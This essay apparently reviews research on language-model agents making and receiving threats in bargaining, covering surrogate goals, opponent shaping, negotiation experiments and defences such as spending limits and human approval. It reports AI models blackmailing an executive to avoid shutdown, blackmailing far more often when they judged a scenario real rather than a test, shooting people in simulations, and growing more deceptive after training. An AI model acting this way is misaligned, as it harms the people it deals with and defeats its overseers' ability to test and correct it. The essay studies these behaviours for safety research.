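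In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) tested even newer models in November, putting each in charge of a simulated delivery robot that carried a gun. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking its way in 21 of 30 runs, and Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker in 20 of 30. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's Astra 6.2 never shot anyone. These results show that current models still differ greatly in their willingness to do simulated harm. However, the experiment did not test blackmail, and none of these studies gives a blackmail rate for the five models.

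### From making a threat to carrying it out

There is strong evidence that models will issue threats. They issued hundreds in Payne's games and blackmailed an executive in most runs of Anthropic's test. The separate claims that models will carry out their threats, and that others can know this in advance, lack strong support.

There is less evidence that language models carry out their threats. Claude Sonnet 4 threatened to destroy cities in 64% of its games but never did so, even though it used smaller nuclear weapons in 86%. An opponent who knew about this limit could have ignored its threats to destroy cities. GPT-5.2's actions roughly matched its signals 75% of the time, fell short of them 15% of the time and went beyond them 10% of the time. These figures cover all its signals, not only its threats.

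A model's willingness to do harm also doesn't show whether it would carry out a strict threat, which means punishing a refusal even when doing so leaves it worse off. In Payne's games, a more aggressive action could win territory, so a model often had a reason to escalate whether or not it had threatened to. None of these experiments isolates the choice to punish a refusal at a loss.

A researcher could test whether making a threat commits a model to carrying it out by using the earlier example, in which punishing a refusal lowers the threatener's payoff by 5 and gains it nothing. One group of models would make the threat themselves and then decide whether to punish a refusal. Another group would face the same choice without having threatened anyone. If the first group punished more often, having made the threat would itself commit the model to some degree.

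### Knowing in advance what a model will do

In Payne's games, the models' forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move between 51% and 66% of the time. They were often wrong at deadlines, when accuracy mattered most, because GPT-5.2's earlier behaviour was a poor guide to what it would do then.

A target who could read a threatening agent's private plan would predict its actions much better than one who saw only its announcements. In the single-model groups that Shi and colleagues studied, the action matched the announcement 51% of the time and the private plan about 86% of the time. But the threatener would have to share the plan and prove that it was the real one, and an agent that knew the target was reading might write something different.

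A target might also measure the agent's behaviour in a way that isn't possible with a human threatener. If it had the same model and instructions, it could refuse the demand from each of a thousand copies and count how many carried out the threat. If 65% did, this would have the same effect as the lottery in the earlier example, without the threatener having to publish any odds.

Copies of an agent may behave differently in a test than the agent does in the real case. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether the blackmail scenario was a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. Suppose a target faces a demand for 40 and would lose 100 if the threat were carried out, so it should pay if the chance of that after a refusal is above 40%. If the real chance were 55.1%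 but the target's tests showed 6.5%, it would wrongly refuse.

The target could also test a thousand replies on copies of the model and send the one that most often persuaded the copies to give up. A threatener would be vulnerable to this if they used a widely available model with instructions the target could guess.

### Can a model that reconsiders serve as a commitment?

A language model that controls the harm chooses again at each step whether to inflict it, with the target's refusal and arguments in its context, so its earlier threat doesn't bind it. If it considers only what its principal gains, it won't carry out the threat, like the threatener with a stop button.

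A language model could still make a threat believable if it had a stable tendency to punish, as the kidnapper's temper does in Selten's model. The models tested so far don't look stable enough. GPT-5.2's behavior changed with the deadline, Claude's honesty ranged from perfect to poor depending on the game, and GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero when Anthropic removed the conflict of goals. Developers also partly control the tendency. Kutasov and colleagues changed it considerably with further training, so a gang that rents access to a model can't be sure how the next version will behave. A gang that downloads a model can keep it unchanged, but can also replace it at any time.

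#### Prompts

Anthropic's results suggest that the simplest remedy, instructing the model to carry out every threat, wouldn't be enough on its own. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. An order to punish might be no more reliable, especially if the model objected to the harm. The target also usually can't see the instructions, and the principal can rewrite them after the target refuses.

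Stronger language doesn't make an agent's threat more credible. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests based on game theory, includes prompts in which the other party states an intention, and others in which it has signed a binding contract with independent verification and damages for breaking it. An agent can easily make either claim, even if it is false. The contract binds the agent's principal only if it exists and somebody will enforce it, which is unlikely for a contract to commit extortion.

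#### Published code

A model can also write a program that decides for it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports on models that did this in games where each side can read the other's code, and whose programs analysed the opponent's code and adapted to it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that such studies have found deception as well as cooperation, so publishing code doesn't make an agent harmless or easy to understand.

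More rigorous programs act only on what they can prove about each other. For instance, a program might cooperate if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate too, so two programs can cooperate without being identical. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) formalizes such programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. Claude models wrote most of its roughly 159,000 lines of Lean.

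These proofs concern small, exactly defined programs. If a program queries a language model to decide whether to punish, its published code shows that it will make the query but not whether it will punish. *Conditional Recall* (2025) also notes the familiar problems of code that the other side can't fully inspect or that its owner can change afterwards.

*Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) describes a bargaining agent that keeps language out of the decision. A fixed function chooses each move, usually in under a millisecond, and the agent uses messages only to argue for that move. Nobody can talk such an agent out of its rule, but the rule itself makes the agent raise its offer after a rejection and never walk away. An opponent who knew that could keep rejecting offers, at least until they would lose more from further delay than they would gain from the next increase. The agent also sets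 a higher minimum offer for humans than for other AI agents (37% of the total versus 26%), which would give an AI opponent a reason to pass as human.

#### Restricted permissions

Permissions can constrain an agent more firmly than instructions because they determine what it can do. A threatener could let a timer control the harm, let the model write the messages, and give the model no way to stop the timer or reduce the demand. The target could then persuade the model to back down and still suffer the harm. The timer, rather than the model, makes this threat credible, and only if the threatener can't stop it either.

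Restrictions on an agent can also make its threat empty. The email agent in Anthropic's scenario could send messages without anyone's approval. If a person had been required to approve each message, the agent could not have sent its threat without the approver seeing it, or exposed the affair by itself. An executive who knew about that restriction could have gone ahead with the shutdown, even if the agent would have carried out its threat given the chance.

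## Experiments with language models as targets of threats

A firm that lets a language model negotiate for it has to expect someone to threaten the model. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) studied how models respond to threats in 101 invented scenarios. In one, a company called ScamCo tries to sell a restaurant owner a place in its online directory. He declines, and ScamCo says it will pay to spread damaging rumours about his restaurant unless he buys. The model must advise the owner whether to give in. The researchers collected 20 answers per scenario from each model, because a model may answer the same question differently each time.

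### Giving in to threats that do no harm

In preliminary tests, some models never gave in to threats. Others gave in even to pointless threats, meaning ones that couldn't hurt the person they were advising. An example would be a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models learn this from human writing, which contains few pointless threats. If someone in a story demands $100 and threatens to bake nine loaves of extremely salty bread otherwise, the other character probably has a reason to fear this. A model trained to predict text would then predict that the character pays.

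The models that never gave in may have learned to refuse in a later stage of training, when developers reward answers that people approve of. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of models, one from before that stage and one from after, on how well they predicted 10,050 human decisions, mostly in bargaining and similar games with several rounds. The earlier version predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. They conclude that the later training shifts models towards behaviour that people endorse rather than what people actually do. Many people would endorse never paying an extortionist, although plenty of victims pay. However, the study did not test the models' own choices, only their predictions about people.

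A model that gives in to pointless threats is extremely easy to exploit. The threatener doesn't need stolen files or any means of hurting anyone, and can make another pointless threat the next day.

For their main experiment, Oesterheld and colleagues needed models that gave in to some threats and refused others. They therefore told the models to ignore threats that were harmless, impossible or not believable, and to give in to highly effective ones, such as a hacker's demand for $10,000 to keep a company's customer data private. The rates at which the models gave in depend on these instructions and don't measure how often a model would give in without them.

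### A harmless target for threats

The experiment was about surrogate goals, which are meant to redirect threats toward something the principal doesn't care about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later.

*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann) gives the example of a woman who decides to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Someone who wants her money can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. She may still pay, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

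People can choose an AI agent's goals, even though they can't easily change what they themselves care about. In an example that Oesterheld and colleagues use, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob tells his agent to treat a threat by Alice to burn $100 exactly as seriously as the advertising threat. If Alice threatens to burn the money instead, and carries out the threat when the agent refuses, she loses $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

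For Alice to have no reason to prefer the advertisements, burning the money must cost her the same amount, Bob's agent must give in to both threats equally often, and she must believe that it will.

The earlier example of the threatener with a machine shows how much this can reduce targets' losses. The threatener demands 60 and loses 5 if it carries out the harm, which would cost 70% of targets 100 and the rest 30. The 70% pay and the rest refuse, so the threatener makes 40.5 on average and targets lose 51. If every target's agent instead treats a threat to burn 5 of the threatener's own money as if it were the original threat, the same targets pay and the threatener still makes 40.5. But refusers no longer suffer the harm, so targets' average loss falls to 42.

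The payments haven't changed, so a surrogate goal protects a firm from the damage done when extortion fails, but not from losing money to extortion.

### Improvements that don't depend on who would have won

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, a term Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. These are changes that leave every party at least as well off as before, however they would otherwise have played. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken.

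| What the players choose | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the new game, each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and both have committed to act on the combination in a set way. This creates gains because the second player also has a third move, conceding, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never concede voluntarily, since swerving is always better for them, but conceding produces a total of 8, while every other outcome produces 6 or less. If only the first player writes "dare", the second concedes and the first hands over 3, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they draw lots and actually crash with a probability of 5/12.

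Each new payoff is halfway between the old one and 5, so the incentives are the same. If both players randomise, for instance, each dares one time in six in either game. The players only have to agree that people will play two games with the same structure in the same way, not on who would have backed down, which is usually the point in dispute. Real crashes become less than half as common.

Making only the crash less painful would work less well, because daring would become safer and both players would do it more, so the other outcomes have to improve too.

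*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the idea to programs that can read each other's code. If their default choices would lead to a wasteful clash, the programs switch to an outcome that is better for both. The paper calls this switch renegotiation.

The players may still disagree about which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on large numbers of randomly generated games and found that letting players pay each other made improvements much more common and larger. Allowing payments also tended to make choosing between improvements harder, because the players could argue about the payments.

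### Four ways to give a model a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues tried four methods of making a model respond to a threat to burn money as it would to an ordinary threat.

The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, which is further training on examples. In April 2024, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 69 of the scenarios and tested it on the other 32. Training it on its own earlier answers to ordinary threats worked better than training it on answers from the more capable GPT-4.

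The third method had three steps. The model first checked whether somebody was threatening to burn their own money. If so, it rewrote the scenario with the ordinary threat in place of the surrogate one. It then answered the rewritten scenario in a fresh context that didn't mention surrogate goals. Without the fresh context, the model might refuse to give in because burning money wouldn't hurt anyone. The fourth method was the same except that a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 did the rewriting.

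They measured success by comparing how often a model gave in to the ordinary threat before the change with how often it gave in to the surrogate threat afterwards. They squared the difference in each scenario and averaged the results. In a simple average, errors in opposite directions would have cancelled out, so a model that gave in too often in half the scenarios and too rarely in the other half would have looked perfect. A threatener could exploit such a model by burning money only where it worked best.

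Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of how often a model gives in. The measured rates for two identical models that each give in half the time would typically differ by about 16 percentage points by chance, so Oesterheld and colleagues subtracted the expected effect of chance.

They also checked for side effects. A model with this goal shouldn't start trying to save money from fire in general, for example by campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. They wrote 1,216 scenarios without threats in which the model could stop money from burning, and measured how much its choices changed.

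| Method | Match between responses to the two threats | Change in scenarios without threats |
|---|---|---|
| simple prompt | much worse than the others | slightly over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without |
| fine-tuning | best | about 9 points |
| three steps | close second | 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, but the simple prompt changed them more. The prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because it refused more questions, but did not affect GPT-4's results. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall because a model that detects no surrogate threat answers exactly as it would without the method. But the method often failed with GPT-3.5 because the model refused to write out the ordinary threat, which left usable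 answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

These models are all long out of date. A newer one might follow the simple prompt well, but it might also be better at detecting that a surrogate threat is harmless.

### Would a threatener go along with it?

The experiment tested only whether the target's agent responds equally to the two threats. Nobody played the threatener, so the experiment provides no evidence that real threateners would believe a surrogate goal is genuine or switch to threatening it.

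They would have good reason for doubt. Once the threatener has announced that it will burn 5 unless it gets 60, the target would save 60 by switching off the surrogate goal and refusing. A threatener who foresees this will threaten the original harm. The target therefore needs to commit to keeping the surrogate goal, but stop buttons and secret reprogramming undermine that commitment just as they undermine a threatener's. With the three-step method, the principal could cancel the goal by deleting the step that rewrites the threat.

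Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, describes another obstacle: it is hard for others to tell that an agent has a surrogate goal. We mostly learn what others value by watching what they do. Someone who keeps avoiding danger evidently wants to live, but an agent with a well-designed surrogate goal does not act on that goal until a threat arrives. The fewer side effects the goal has, the less evidence there is that the agent has it. To provide evidence, the agent could spend some money pursuing the goal, or its developers could make its goals open to inspection.

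The threatener's costs may also be private. In the running example, suppose the harm is an advertising campaign that costs the threatener 5 but wins it customers worth 3. Threatening the campaign then earns it 41.4 on average, more than the 40.5 it earns from threatening to burn 5. The target's agents would have to give in to surrogate threats slightly more often, about 71.4% of the time instead of 70%, for the threatener to prefer them. The target's average loss would be about 43, still well below 51. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) analyses this trade-off mathematically. A surrogate goal can't help much if the campaign would win customers worth more than 5, because the threatener would then want to run it whether or not the target paid.

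A threatener could also threaten both goals at once to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal whose threatened outcome can be made more severe, such as one where bigger spheres are worse, so that a threatener can increase the pressure without also threatening the original goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently thought of a similar idea, objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would have reason to change its goals again, because it would now care about the spheres and want another surrogate goal to protect them from threats. Baumann replied that the agent could also value keeping its new goals, and that an updateless agent wouldn't have the problem because it would follow the policy that was best from the start.

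A surrogate goal's main advantage over refusing every threat is that it leaves the threatener no worse off, so the threatener has no reason to punish the target for adopting one. But DiGiovanni warns in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might first lock in other commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements like this one.

Responses also become harder to match outside simple scenarios. Oesterheld and colleagues allowed the model only to give in or refuse, but a real business could answer negative advertisements with positive ones, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money is.

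### Teaching an opponent to lose

A target's agent that learns from experience is also vulnerable because its opponents supply that experience. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used a method they call ShapeLLM to train one copy of a small language model, Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, to influence what another copy learned.

The two copies played simple games in episodes of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner adjusted itself after each episode to earn more points, as if its opponent would never change. The other copy, the shaper, adjusted itself only after five episodes, based on its total points. It could therefore learn that losing some points early increased its total by influencing the learner. The shaper also received a running count of how earlier rounds had turned out.

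| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. The learner ended up cooperating nearly every time with a shaper that nearly always defected, though it would have earned at least 1 a round by always defecting. It did worse than the victim of an extortionate strategy, who can always get the payoff from mutual defection. During training, the shaper cooperated a lot at first, cut back sharply, held steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and then slowly cut back further.

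In Chicken, by contrast, the learner was right to give in. If one player swerves and the other goes straight, the one who swerves gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither swerves, both lose 5. When two ordinary learners played, one ended up swerving, and it could be either of them. The shaper went straight early in training and kept doing so, which made swerving the learner's best choice. This is close to an ordinary commitment, except that the learner discovered it through collisions.

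In matching pennies, one player wins by matching the other's choice of heads or tails, and the other wins by not matching. Neither player has a good way to give in, and the only safe approach is to choose at random. The shaper made the learner predictable and won almost every round.

Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a running count of the current episode's results. The learner gained no consistent advantage, so seeing the count wasn't enough to produce these findings.

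Shaping can also help both sides. In a game where two hunters earn the most if both hunt a stag, pairs of ordinary learners mostly hunted hares and averaged 1.30 each. When one player was a shaper, both earned 3.96.

The players were two copies of one small model choosing between two moves, with no conversation or explicit threats. The shaper also had many rounds of practice against the learner, which a gang wouldn't have against a firm it attacks once. The finding is more relevant to a widely used negotiating agent whose developer keeps training it on its own negotiations. Freezing the model would prevent this kind of influence, though opponents could then study its unchanging behaviour.

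### Negotiators that know the other side's limit

Most negotiating agents will spend more time haggling over prices than answering threats, and haggling is easier to study. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models negotiate the price of cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. The seller had a lowest acceptable price and the buyer a highest one, and a deal was always possible. Negotiations lasted up to six rounds, and in each round both sides named a price and sent a message. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint of the two.

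Sometimes one side knew the other's limit, while the other side knew only a range. In theory, the better-informed side should do better, which is evidently why BlackCat paid for information about its victims' limits. With all five models, however, the less-informed side got the better deal. Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the buyer, got 70% of the available gains when only the seller knew both limits, but 32% when only the buyer knew both. When both sides were fully informed, they split the gains almost equally.

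Miceli-Barone and colleagues think that having less information worked like a commitment to a tough position. In about two-thirds of cases, the less-informed side opened with a price that the other side could never accept. The informed side, which knew that a deal was possible, made a less demanding first offer and conceded more.

A language model acting as judge rated honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for full helpfulness even against the speaker's own interest. The informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, which means they mostly made misleading claims without quite lying. The uninformed agents were slightly more trusting than the middle of the scale. Neither the deception nor the trust led to better prices for the informed agents.

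This result doesn't show that a firm can safely reveal its limit to a gang. The same model played both sides, and even the less-informed side had information that some deal was possible. The result also disappeared in an older and smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Training can also make an agent much better at using the information it has.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B as a buyer or a seller, rewarding it only for its share of the gains. Training the buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the available gains, and training the seller raised it by 35% or 47%, depending on the algorithm. Honesty fell by 0.35 points in trained buyers and by up to 0.72 in trained sellers, although deception was not part of the reward. Trained buyers also became slightly more credulous.

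With the more aggressive seller, the average price was above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer would have done better to walk away. A trade happens only if the seller's price is no higher than the buyer's bid, and the final price is the midpoint of the two, so it can never exceed the bid. The buyer must therefore have bid more than its limit, although its instructions stated that limit.

When one model learned to play both roles against itself, sellers gained at buyers' expense and more negotiations failed. When only one side was fully informed, total gains fell by up to 14% of the available amount. An arms race between trained negotiators could therefore make the two sides worse off overall, as more reliable commitments can.

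Trained buyers and sellers gained their advantage in different ways. The trained buyer's advantage came mostly from its messages, and it almost vanished when the researchers removed them and left only the prices. Without messages, the trained seller still got high prices, but its success rate in one condition fell from 63% to 2.5%. An agent that ignored everything except prices would be harder to persuade, but it might also miss many deals.

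### Repeated pressure in a live contest

Opponents in an open contest change from hour to hour, unlike laboratory opponents, which stay the same unless researchers retrain them. For *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) entered five agents in the August 2026 GLEE competition, where hundreds of agents and some people played bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games against each other. The five agents followed fixed or statistical rules and didn't consult a language model before each move.

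In the persuasion game, a seller knows which of 20 items are good and which are bad and can recommend any of them, and the buyer decides whether to pay. Galat and Rizoiu randomly varied how many of the bad items their agents recommended, from none to all.

A buyer can sometimes profit from following a seller who recommends everything. Suppose half the items are good and each costs 1. If a good item is worth 3, an average item is worth 1.5, so the buyer should buy them all. If a good item is worth only 1.5, an average item is worth 0.75, and the buyer should follow recommendations only from a seller who recommends no more than half of the bad items.

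Opponents responded roughly as predicted. In games of the first kind, recommending everything raised sales from 61% of items to 81%, about half the largest increase possible in theory. In games of the second kind, it lowered sales by about 7 percentage points. Buyers facing a seller who recommended everything bought 78% of the time in the first round, but by the sixth they bought no more often than buyers with an honest seller. More persuasive wording made no clear difference.

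Opponents also became tougher in the bargaining game. Over 18 hours, the share of nearly equal offers that the same named agents accepted fell from 45% to 33%. A measurement of how far an opponent can be pushed may therefore be out of date by the next day.

None of these games involved threats, but a target that can't tell bluffs from real threats faces a similar calculation. If its critical risk is 60%, it should pay as long as at least 60% of the threats it receives are real, so a threatener can bluff some of the time and still be paid. But a buyer finds out after each purchase whether the item was bad, whereas a target that pays never learns whether the threat was a bluff. An agent that always paid might therefore not become any tougher.

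### Limits, refusal rules and human approval

A firm can restrict what its agent can agree to, no matter what someone persuades the agent to say. The firm could set a spending limit in software outside the model, forbid payments in response to threats, or require a person to approve each payment.

We can compare them using the earlier ransomware example. The firm expects to lose $900,000 if it refuses. If it pays, it still has a 10% chance of losing $1,000,000, so paying costs the ransom plus an average of $100,000. Suppose its spending limit is $300,000 and a person takes a day to approve a payment, during which the firm loses another $100,000 of business. Assume also that the person judges correctly, the refusal rule recognises every threat, and the model tends to give in to pointless threats.

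| Defence | Pointless threat demanding $5,000 | Gang that settles for $250,000 | Gang that won't go below $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| spending limit | $5,000 | $350,000 | $900,000 |
| refusal rule | nothing | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| human approval | some of a person's time | $450,000 | $600,000 |

In the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, software that capped the buyer's bids at its spending limit would have stopped every losing trade without blocking any good ones, because the limit was correct and never changed. In the ransomware example, by contrast, a limit that someone set too low before the attack costs the firm $400,000 when the gang won't go below $400,000.

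The limit also doesn't prevent payments below it. Someone who discovered that the agent gives in to pointless threats could demand $5,000 a hundred times, so the firm needs to limit the total as well as each payment.

Refusal rules are the most rigid of the three, since the firm loses the same amount whether or not it could have settled cheaply. The table leaves out their main benefit, deterrence, which works only on gangs that know about the rule and would lose something by attacking without getting paid.

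The rule also depends on recognising threats. Oesterheld and colleagues needed to detect only threats to burn one's own money, and their prompt told the model to ignore any other instructions in the text it was checking. Even so, some models at first took "burning money" to mean wasting it, and so gave in to pointless threats. A general rule would be harder to apply, because a threatener can word its demand to look like a supplier's unpaid bill. A ban on certain payments, such as any transfer to a new account, would be harder to evade through wording, but it would also block payments to some real suppliers.

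Human approval is the least rigid, because a person can respond to unforeseen circumstances. But it delays the firm's response, and the gang can make that delay more harmful by setting a short deadline. The gang can also try to persuade the approver. If the approver reads only the agent's summary, a message that misled the agent may mislead them too. They should therefore see the original messages. A busy manager might also defer to the agent, as the missile defence operators in Iraq deferred to their system.

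Requiring approval also makes it harder for the firm to hold out for a lower price. A firm could let its agent settle small claims alone, within a monthly total, and send anything larger to a manager. If the agent then said it couldn't pay more, a gang that knew about this arrangement would have little reason to believe it and would ask for the manager.
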